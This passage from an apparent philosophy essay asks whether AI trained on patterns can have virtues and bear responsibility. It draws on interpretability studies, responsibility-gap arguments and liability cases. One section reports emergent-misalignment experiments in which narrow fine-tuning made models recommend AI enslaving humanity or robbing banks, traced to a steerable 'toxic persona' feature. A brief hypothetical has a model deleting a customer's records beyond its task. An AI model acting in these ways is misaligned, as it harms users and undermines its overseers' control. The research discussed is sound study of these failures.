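For the statistical form of the reply, Howard and Muntean borrow a definition from the philosopher John Doris. To have a virtue, on this definition, is to act well with markedly more than chance probability in the relevant conditions. An honest agent is one for which

P(honest act | occasion for honesty)

is well above chance. A machine can satisfy this definition whatever is inside it, and a few lapses do not disqualify it.

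A fair baseline for "chance" is the score of a system that ignores every morally relevant feature, which may be far above 50%. In the ward test described earlier, a model that always answered "leave" scored 75%.

"Markedly" has to mean more than statistically significant. Suppose a machine has 10,000 opportunities to deceive someone and is honest in 5,200 of them. If it decided by flipping a coin, it would be honest at least that often only about three times in 100,000. The result is almost certainly not luck, but nobody would trust a machine that deceives people 48% of the time.

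The choice of relevant conditions matters most. Kant's shopkeeper is honest on every occasion when honesty is good for business, so if those are the relevant conditions, he has the virtue of honesty. To exclude him, the conditions must include occasions when cheating would be more profitable. Somebody has to decide which temptations an honest agent should withstand, and that decision is partly a moral judgment.

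Doris used the definition to cast doubt on *human* virtue. In *Lack of Character* (2002), he drew on experiments such as John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Doris concluded that most people have only narrow traits, such as being helpful when not in a hurry.

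This helps defenders of the machine, because inconsistent conduct can't disqualify a machine if it doesn't disqualify us. But if general virtues are rare, a record of what people do will contain few examples of them, and a machine that fits the record well will learn to help in the situations where people help, such as when they are not in a hurry.

### Real patterns

A critic might say that a regularity with exceptions exists only in the observer's mind. Daniel Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every data point.

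Suppose the care robot has given 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and someone wants to send them to a colleague who already has the case descriptions. Listing the verdicts takes 1,000 bits. If a rule that takes 50 bits to state predicts all of them, the sender needs only those 50 bits. If the rule is wrong in a share *q* of the cases, the sender must also say which ones, and this takes about 1,000 × *H*(*q*) bits, where

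*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

With 5% exceptions, *H* is 0.286, so the exceptions take 286 bits and the whole message takes 336.

| Share of exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 50 | 286 | 336 |
| 20% | 50 | 722 | 772 |
| 40% | 50 | 971 | 1,021 |

The pattern with 5% exceptions is real though imperfect, because it cuts the message to about a third of its length. Once exceptions reach about 37%, using the pattern saves nothing over listing the verdicts.

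Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs and desires. We predict what people will do by assuming they act rationally on what they believe and want, which works far better than chance and takes far less effort than tracking their neurons. He held that beliefs are real because they are part of a pattern that makes such predictions possible. A defender can make the same argument for a machine's honesty. If "it tells the truth even when a lie would please the user" predicts a model's answers, and the only alternative is a calculation with billions of weights, then the model's honesty is a real pattern.

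This argument has two limits. First, the printed list contains the same pattern as the robot's conduct, so a real pattern in conduct can't show that anything reasoned. Second, the test favours the shortest description, which may include a prejudice. Suppose the 50 exceptions among the 1,000 verdicts are exactly the verdicts on patients with a foreign accent, and a clause that reverses the verdict for them takes 20 bits. The message then shrinks from 336 bits to 70. By Dennett's standard, the rule that includes the prejudice captures the pattern better than the decent rule with exceptions.

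### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Defenders of the emergent form need evidence that something inside a machine unifies its moral conduct. The most striking evidence comes from the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for instance by recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

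Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code meant for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not responsible.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad code is not needed either. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A model trained only on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't just be safety training wearing off.

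To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of about two million features before and after the bad training, then tested the 1,000 most promising by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model runs. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

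Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain would give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain reduces the model's error when it is trained on such advice. This also strengthens the villain's other tendencies, such as a willingness to rob banks. This would also explain why the security class made a difference, since a helpful teacher would write insecure code for students who asked for it.

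*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment by training four openly available models on harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the trained models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good advice in the same fields. Steering worked in both directions here too. Adding a single feature to one well-behaved model, Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than the harmful training had produced. Steering three of the models with 50 randomly chosen features each had almost no effect, so the misalignment does not result from just any disturbance to a model.

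These results strongly suggest that the models' conduct on different topics has shared internal causes, but a family of related features fits the evidence better than a single moral faculty does. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues identified as likely causes of misalignment produced it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They also found a moderate or high degree of overlap between the changes training made to a model's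 internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

Some of the features also have little to do with morality. In one of the misaligned medical models, Vetter and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. This seems more likely to have restored the manner of a careful assistant, and good conduct with it, than a concern for patients.

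The defender can still draw considerable support from these experiments. A machine that had only memorised separate verdicts would not start recommending bank robbery because it was trained on bad advice about brakes. These models' conduct depends on something more general, which no single weight contains. But virtue in the ordinary sense is a *settled* disposition, and these dispositions are easy to change. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Almost none of its answers were misaligned afterwards. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. If a short programming course could turn a person malicious and another could reverse the change, we would suspect that they had been playing a part.

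Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these human-written texts did not make them coherently misaligned. Training them on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did produce coherent misalignment, in up to 10% of answers. One possible explanation they give is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already has to the role of assistant, rather than teaching it a new one. If this is right, a model can learn from records of human wickedness without becoming wicked, and its behaviour depends on which of the recorded characters its builders train it to play.

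### Moral distinctions inside the model

Other researchers have looked for moral distinctions in models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Researchers average the hidden states for each of two kinds of text and call the difference between the two averages a direction.

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for descriptions of acceptable acts and (1, 2) for unacceptable ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). Researchers score a new act by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The acceptable average scores 5 and the unacceptable one 0. An act at (1.5, 2) scores 1, close to the unacceptable average. Adding half the direction moves it to (2.5, 1.5), which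 scores 3.5, closer to the acceptable average. If this addition also makes the model's verdict more favourable, the direction is a pattern that researchers can detect and that can also influence what the model does.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 14 models, each concern had its own direction. The directions were already present in versions that had only been pretrained, so the models must have learned them from ordinary text. Some of the directions distinguished the relevant online posts only slightly better than chance. But in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of a direction steadily increased the weight the model gave to that concern in a moral questionnaire.

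A direction that separates moral from neutral text might not be specifically moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with pairs of short phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed by another standard, such as trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion. In each of 14 models, they found ten attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that had a large effect on the moral verdicts. The same heads were just as important for the verdicts on hedges, manners and imprudent shortcuts.

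The models rely on these heads. On 400 one-sentence moral scenarios written by other researchers, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models also identified the relevant standard correctly for 81% to 92% of the phrases, but this information contributed little to the verdict. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction for specifically moral words in eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better act usually fell by only 2% to 11%.

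The results of the two studies are compatible. A model can represent care and loyalty separately, as Yu and colleagues found, and still use general mechanisms for judging good and bad to reach its verdict. People may do the same, since psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate faculty. Either way, the absence of a moral module in these models proves little about whether they can reason morally.

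However, general machinery for good and bad can lead models to confuse moral value with other kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages, but −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Moral value also distorted some models' estimates of prices. The people and commercial models in the study rated grammar without this distortion. Suppressing the direction for morality removed the confusion in the affected models, which is good evidence that this direction had been influencing their answers.

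Irrelevant information can also affect models' choices. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had models decide for someone called Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Each model first read about something good, bad or neutral that Alex had done on an unrelated occasion. Good deeds made most of the eight models more likely to return the money. The researchers then calculated a direction from the difference between good and neutral histories. Adding it while a model read a neutral history raised the probability of the most honest choice by up to 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16. A direction based on events that were pleasant but not moral usually had a weaker effect.

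La Cava and Tagarelli found that in seven of the eight models, the layer where they could best detect Alex's history was not the one where changing that history had the most effect on the choice. This matters when looking for morality inside a model, because information can be easy to detect there and still play little part in the decision.

A direction may also reflect wording instead of ideas. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found separate directions in three models for the verdict and for whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences. Steering with either one changed the models' judgments. But on 32 newly worded questions, the second direction identified the kind of appeal only 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi therefore declines to call the result internalised moral reasoning. Similarly, many of the features that Liga and colleagues had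 first taken to be moral responded mainly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase about the harvest after steady rain if it ended in "is morally".

Researchers can sometimes trace a particular moral habit to its source. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effects. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the side effect is bad, but few say he helped it intentionally if it is good. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models acquire the same asymmetry during fine-tuning, in their middle and later layers. Replacing some of the activity in those layers with activity from the pretrained version reduced the gap between the two cases from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Philosophers still dispute whether people judge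 the chairman correctly, so it is unclear whether this change repaired a bias or removed a piece of ordinary moral thinking.

### What "emergent" leaves unexplained

Critics can object that "emergent" often just means that nobody knows how something happened. A defender who says only that a model's morality emerges from its weights has not explained how it arises.

In machine learning, an ability is also called emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that the suddenness can come from how researchers score a task, though some writers treat it as a sign that something new has come into being. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only if it gets all ten steps right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 60%, and at 99% in 90%. The score rises sharply even though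 the skill improves gradually. A sudden jump in a moral test score would therefore be poor evidence that a model had acquired moral agency.

The steering experiments are a partial answer, because they identify causes that researchers can manipulate instead of just calling morality "emergent". They still fall well short of what researchers achieved with the network that learned to add by rotating numbers around a circle, whose method they could state. No one can yet state how a language model gets from a described act to a verdict. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what any of the attention heads they studied computes.

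It is even harder to say what would make an emergent pattern a *moral* one. Zgliczyński-Cuber proposes distinguishing genuine moral patterns from statistical artefacts by whether they appear across cultures, are logically coherent, yield judgments about new cases and remain stable over time. These are sensible tests of whether a pattern is general, but a bad pattern could pass all of them. Favouring one's own group over strangers, for example, is found in every known society, can be stated coherently, applies easily to new groups and has lasted throughout recorded history.

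### Frequencies, reasons and authority

A pattern in an agent's behaviour, even a real one, is not a reason for acting. If a relative asks why the nurse left a patient alone, she doesn't answer the question by saying "I do that in 95% of such cases." She would have to mention something about the patient, such as that the patient understood what she was refusing. We can use Doris's definition to identify a reliable agent, but reliability isn't what makes each act right or what a good agent has in mind.

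A defender can answer that the frequency is meant as evidence of a disposition, not as the reason itself, and that the disposition has a basis inside the system that may well respond to reasons. Here the statistical form of the reply has to rely on the emergent one, because only facts about the system's internal workings could distinguish a machine that weighs considerations from a printed list with the same record.

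A critic may point out that steering changes a verdict without changing any of the reasons for it. Alex's situation is the same before and after the researchers add their direction, yet the choice shifts. If this meant that reasons had played no part in the choice, the same argument would apply to people. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the brain just above and behind the right ear, and their participants then judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. This shows that the capacity to judge by intentions has a physical basis that others can interfere with, not that people never use it. Steering is the same kind of evidence about models. The influence of Alex's irrelevant good deed is more damaging, because without any interference the model gave weight to something that was not a reason, though people are prone to this fault too.

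Neither form of the reply gives a pattern any moral authority. The rule with the clause about accents was the best description of the robot's verdicts, and if the robot had an internal feature for accents, that feature would be as real and causally effective as the toxic persona. We can't derive an "ought" from facts about a machine's hidden states any more than we could from the ward's records. Wang and colleagues could call their feature toxic only because they had already decided which answers were bad.

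The emergent form therefore defeats one argument in the first half of the simplicity objection, that a machine made only of fitted values can't reason because none of those values reasons. The statistical form shows only that if a machine has a character at all, that character can be good despite lapses. To show that a machine does reason morally, a defender would need to find internal states that play the whole role of reasoning, which includes changing when someone shows that a consideration was mistaken. There is now reasonable evidence that language models have internal states that represent moral considerations and influence verdicts, but none of the experiments behind it tested whether those states change in response to a good objection.

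The second half of the objection, about responsibility, still stands, because something can be emergent and a real pattern without being a fit target for blame. A hurricane arises from the interaction of air and water, and forecasters can describe it in far fewer bits than it would take to list the movements of its molecules, but nobody holds it responsible for the damage. A model with a toxic persona is more like a person than a hurricane is, since it answers when someone speaks to it. But 120 examples of secure code improved the misaligned model's conduct, and no one had to reproach it. The researchers adjusted the model, which according to the objection is all anyone can do with a fitted pattern.

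## Who is responsible when a pattern-trained machine does wrong?

Adjusting a machine may stop it from causing the same harm again, but it doesn't help the person it has already harmed. Suppose a patient refuses her insulin, the care robot leaves her alone because it doesn't detect that she is delirious, and she dies during the night. Her family will want to know why this happened and who is responsible, and they will learn neither from being told that the hospital has retrained the robot.

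### Causing, answering and paying

The robot is causally responsible for the patient's death if phoning the doctor would have saved the patient. Causal responsibility does not require a mind, since frost can be causally responsible for a burst pipe.

Answerability means having to give one's reasons when asked. If a nurse had left the patient alone, the family could have asked her why, and she would have owed them an answer. Accountability means being open to blame, sanction or a duty to repair the harm. The nurse might be answerable but not to blame, for instance if she could show that the patient had seemed lucid and that a doctor had approved the delay.

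A person can be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. In England, a farmer generally has to pay for the damage his cattle do when they stray onto a neighbour's land, even if he fenced them in carefully. A stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond deserves severe blame, but English law usually gives the parents no claim against him.

### No reasons, no responsibility

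In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) connect responsibility with reasoning and present the connection as a problem for their own design. They propose a machine that learns virtues partly by observing people of exemplary character, inferring their goals and practising pursuing them. Such a machine would not follow rules blindly. They think it would be poor judgment for a car to still be waiting at a red light after three hours. But if the car then crossed and hit a cyclist, somebody would have to explain the decision.

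A machine built on duties could cite a duty as its reason for acting, and one built on consequences could cite the results it expected. A virtuous machine would have to show how experience had formed its dispositions, but Berberich and Diepold think it almost impossible to extract understandable reasons from a network's weights.

1. An agent can take responsibility for an act only if it can give its reasons for the act.
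2. A machine whose dispositions lie in the weights of a network cannot give its reasons.
3. Therefore such a machine cannot take responsibility for what it does.

If this is right, the machine cannot bear responsibility because it does not act on reasons it can state, so the two halves of the simplicity objection are one objection.

The first premise is too strong. A driver concussed in a crash may remember nothing of the minutes before it. She cannot say why she drove through a red light, but she is still to blame because she was able to recognise and act on reasons at the time.

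The second premise is less plausible now that language models produce reasons fluently, though tests show that these reasons are often not what produced the answer. But even an accurate report of its reasons would not be enough to make a machine responsible. The lifeboat program that changes one input at a time correctly reports that the bribe made the difference, but nobody would say that it had taken responsibility for the verdict by doing so. When a family asks a nurse for her reasons, they are also challenging her. She can defend what she did, or admit that her reason was poor, apologise and act differently next time. An agent that can't take part in this exchange can't answer for its conduct, however much information it gives about itself.

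Berberich and Diepold add that victims have a right to an explanation, which they trace to the European Union's data protection law of 2018. The EU's Court of Justice considered this right in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract following an automated credit check. The company behind the credit check had a duty to explain the result, and the court ruled that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might instead tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. People can therefore have a duty to explain a machine's decision even if the machine cannot explain it.

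### Does responsibility require feeling?

A machine that gave honest reasons and revised them when challenged might still be the wrong kind of thing to blame. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it would also need to feel. She imagines a creature that acts exactly as people do but has no experiences, so it would feel no joy in donating to charity and no guilt in betraying a friend.

Véliz holds that a responsible agent must understand other people's moral claims, such as the claim not to be hurt, which requires having felt some pain. It need not be the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a creature that has never felt anything cannot value anything, so its "values" are only a list of items with a number for the importance of each. If someone asks it to get off her foot because it is hurting her, it may move, but Véliz doubts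 that it is responding to her reason.

Kenneth Himma uses the earlier point about pride and shame to reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. *When Doctors and AI Interact* agrees with Véliz and adds that a responsible agent must be aware of its decisions as its own.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that people often recognise the moral importance of experiences they cannot imagine. We can understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Someone who has known only ordinary sadness should not claim on that basis to understand depression. In such cases we rely on the knowledge that a being is suffering and that this counts against what we are doing. A machine without feelings could have this knowledge, along with a desire that others should not suffer.

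Véliz can answer that these people have all felt *something*, which gave them their basic idea of suffering. Semler reasonably thinks her opponents would then have to explain how feeling a little pain leads to an understanding of morality in general, and why knowledge from other sources could not do the same. But she also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being could exist is partly speculative.

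Semler describes a zombie that has injured someone. It gives its reasons, explains why the act was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. This is a convincing case of answerability, because it is hard to see what further answer the victim could ask for. It is less convincing as a case for punishment. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell does not punish it if it doesn't value freedom. A zombie with a strong desire to go out would at least be frustrated, but whether frustration can be bad for a being that feels nothing is disputed. Semler accepts that some responses would be out of place, such as praise meant to make the zombie happy, and that people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility will resist the argument.

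Two of Véliz's supporting arguments are weaker. One is that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. The same reasoning would excuse people if their choices turned out to follow from their brains and circumstances. The other is that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This was a reasonable description of most systems in 2021, but today's language models readily change their answers when users argue with them, though it is uncertain whether they respond to the quality of the argument.

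Véliz's main worry is practical. If people blame algorithms, those who designed and commissioned them may escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to keep looking for the people involved, but it does not show that a machine could never be responsible as well. One party's responsibility does not reduce another's. If two people rob a bank together, each can be fully to blame. Likewise, a responsible machine would not make its builders any less responsible for their part.

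### Doing wrong without being to blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of consciousness by separating morality from responsibility. They define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. A moral agent is one that can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. This standard is stricter than Doris's definition of virtue, which tolerates some lapses. Floridi and Sanders call their account "mind-less morality" and extend it to animals and organisations.

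Whether something is an agent in this sense depends on how we describe it. The care robot cannot change its own weights after training, so it fails the last condition. If we instead describe the robot over a year of monthly retraining, its rules do change. But the system that changes them includes the nurses who supply new labels, and the nurses have minds.

Floridi and Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be morally accountable for an outcome without being responsible for it. By "accountable" they mean only that the agent is the *source* of the good or evil, whereas responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Accountability in this sense is much closer to causal responsibility than to being open to blame or having a duty to repair the harm. We can say that the robot did something bad, but the patient's family has no grounds on this basis to demand anything from it.

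Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for them. A small child may be only the first kind. If she pushes her brother downstairs, her parents tell her that it was wrong, but they do not hold her fully responsible. Véliz therefore goes too far in objecting that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as responsible.

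A developer could judge its own model in the same way. If a company asked its model to delete some old test files and the model also deleted a customer's records, the company might call the deletion careless, a word people normally use to blame someone. Even after criticising the model, the company would still owe the customer an explanation.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, takes a position between Véliz's and a full acceptance of responsible machines. Philosophers usually ask first whether an agent *is* responsible, and then whether to hold it responsible. Tigard concentrates on holding responsible, a practice that serves several purposes, and looks for parts of it that might work on machines. For example, correction and sanctions can improve the future conduct of a system that learns, whether or not it feels guilty. Tigard admits that this differs from the robust responsibility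 we ascribe to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a machine more intelligent than we are.

Courts already fine companies, which feel no remorse, and this is a precedent for sanctioning machines. But a sanction aimed only at better conduct is not yet blame. Punishing an innocent employee would not make the employee guilty, even if it made everyone else more careful. If holding a model responsible meant only correcting it, then restoring a misaligned model's behaviour with the 120 examples of secure code would count, and the critic and Tigard would merely be using different words for the same adjustment. Tigard has shown that people can usefully direct some of their responsibility practices at machines, but the family of the patient who died is still looking for a person to answer them.

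### Matthias's gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that in some cases there may be no one responsible when a machine does wrong. He starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.

The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

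A machine that learns after it has left the factory has no such fixed specification. Matthias describes an office tower's lift system that adapts to traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters. An engineer could not have found the fault by reading a list of rules either, because a neural network contains none. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the error does not show that somebody built it badly.

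Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does. He argues that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. Part of this argument does not apply to the care robot or to other machines whose weights stay fixed after release, since their builders can test the same system that customers will use. But such machines can still be opaque, so their builders may not know how the machines will respond to untested cases.

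The best reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd can't know whom she will hit. Matthias partly grants this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. He calls this a different point, because there may have been no safer system to sell. But it is the point that matters to the victim of a serious harm. A company that cannot make a machine safe can limit what the machine does, have a person check it, or decide not to sell it.

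Matthias answers the second of these suggestions. One of his examples is a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In such places the benefits may justify using a machine that will certainly make some mistakes, in which case its builders may have done nothing wrong when it makes one.

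Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap depends on human choices, because people decide whether to build machines that nobody can control or explain. On this view, companies cannot use ignorance as an excuse when they could have avoided it. The argument is less helpful when getting a real benefit requires accepting that ignorance, as with the cancer program.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in the same year that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did, much as someone signs a blank cheque. Such a promise would give victims somebody to approach and the officer who made it a strong motive for caution. It could also create a duty to resign or pay. But if the officer took every precaution and the weapon still killed civilians, her promise would not make her guilty of killing them.

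Accidents without a culprit are not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. A learning machine's error feels different because a human who made the same decision might well have been to blame, so people look for someone to blame. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. They risk punishing a scapegoat. If everyone involved acted well, it is right that nobody is blamed, and the victim can be helped in some other way.

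The remaining gap is therefore mainly one of blame, and it arises only when nobody was careless. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together, which made the gap look wider than it is, since a society can require someone to pay without finding anyone guilty. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he stressed a more political obstacle, that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

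### A triage system that learned from nurses

An invented case shows how much people can control and foresee. A company builds a program that sorts emergency patients into "see now" and "can wait". Three hospitals supply 500,000 old records, each labelled with the triage nurse's decision at the time. A fourth hospital buys the program. A 60-year-old woman arrives there with nausea, exhaustion and an aching jaw, but no chest pain. The program returns "can wait" and the nurse on duty accepts this. Three hours later the woman collapses, and a heart attack leaves her with permanent damage.

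Her symptoms were not unusual. John Canto and colleagues reported in 2012 that 42% of women in a large American register of heart attack patients had arrived without chest pain, compared with 31% of men. Some of the nurses in the old records had thought such women were anxious or had an upset stomach.

Before releasing the program, the company tested it on another 50,000 records and found that it agreed with the nurses 95% of the time. Fifty of the records were for women having a heart attack without chest pain. The nurses had told 20 of them to wait. The program assigned those 20 and five others to wait. Because the company measured agreement with the nurses, it counted 20 of these 25 dangerous errors as correct answers. If it had compared the program's decisions with the patients' final diagnoses, it would have found that the program missed half of the women in this group.

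If the fourth hospital sees 50,000 similar patients a year, it should expect about 25 such errors. Anyone who had made the right comparison could have predicted that number, though nobody could have known that this woman would be among the patients affected. The table shows what each group of people controlled and could foresee.

| Who | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
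| Hospitals that supplied the records | Whether to share them, and with what warnings | That old decisions included mistakes |
| Nurses whose decisions became labels | How they treated their own patients | Harm to those patients, but not to strangers years later |
| Data team | Which records to use, and whether to label them by decision or by diagnosis | That a program trained on decisions would repeat bad ones |
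| Engineers who trained the program | The training method and the tests | The error rate for any group they chose to test |
| Managers who deployed it | Whether to buy it, and how much time nurses had to check it | Whatever a local trial would have shown |
| Nurse on duty | Whether to overrule it | That it was sometimes wrong, but not when |

A nurse who dismissed women's symptoms years ago may be to blame for what happened to those women. But she had no idea her notes would train a machine, so it would be harsh to blame her for the later heart attack. The hospitals that supplied the records knew more about how the records would be used, and should at least have told the company that the labels were hurried judgments.

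The data team had much more control. They chose the nurses' decisions as labels because every record contained one, whereas final diagnoses were harder to collect. This was a human choice with moral consequences, and the team should be able to defend it. The engineers then chose a test that could not reveal the problem, although medical research that gave them reason to look at women without chest pain had been available for years.

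How much the nurse on duty is to blame depends on her working conditions. Suppose the managers gave her two minutes per patient, told her the program was 95% accurate, and required a written justification whenever she overruled it. She made the last decision before the harm, so she is the easiest person to accuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, she absorbs the blame for a system over which she had little control. Most of the blame here belongs with the managers. It would be different if she had recognised the warning signs and had plenty of time, but couldn't be bothered to act.

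Each person may have made only a small mistake, and nobody may deserve blame in proportion to the damage. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* notes that many people are already involved in developing, regulating and using technology. This old problem also arises when a bridge collapses. It differs from the gap Matthias described, which arises only when nobody had enough control, because here many people had some. The company can still answer as an organisation, by explaining how its teams divided the work and why it asked no one to compare the verdicts with the diagnoses.

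Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The company used final diagnoses, tested every group it could think of and warned the hospital about the remaining errors, and the managers gave the nurses enough time. The program still missed a patient with a combination of symptoms that no record contained. This is a genuine case of Matthias's responsibility gap, because no one deserves blame. But the patient still needs treatment and money, and she can reasonably ask the hospital for an explanation.

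### Liability without a guilty machine

Courts have dealt with harm by machines for decades. In 1979 a factory robot killed Robert Williams. Four years later, a Michigan jury did not need a theory of the robot's mind to award his family $10 million in a case against the robot's manufacturer.

A legal system could in principle make a machine itself liable, as it does with companies. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposes five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility, partly to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. But a machine that owns nothing can't pay compensation. Somebody would have to give it money or insurance, and a company could use the arrangement to protect the rest of its assets.

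Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, arguing that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website said that he couldn't, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The tribunal took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission.

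The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but the case clearly shows a company attempting the evasion Véliz fears and a tribunal rejecting it. The tribunal could find the company negligent without identifying any employee who deserved moral blame.

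Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The EU adopted it in October 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

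Several of its provisions bear on Matthias's argument. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer can't simply reply that the machine changed by itself. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

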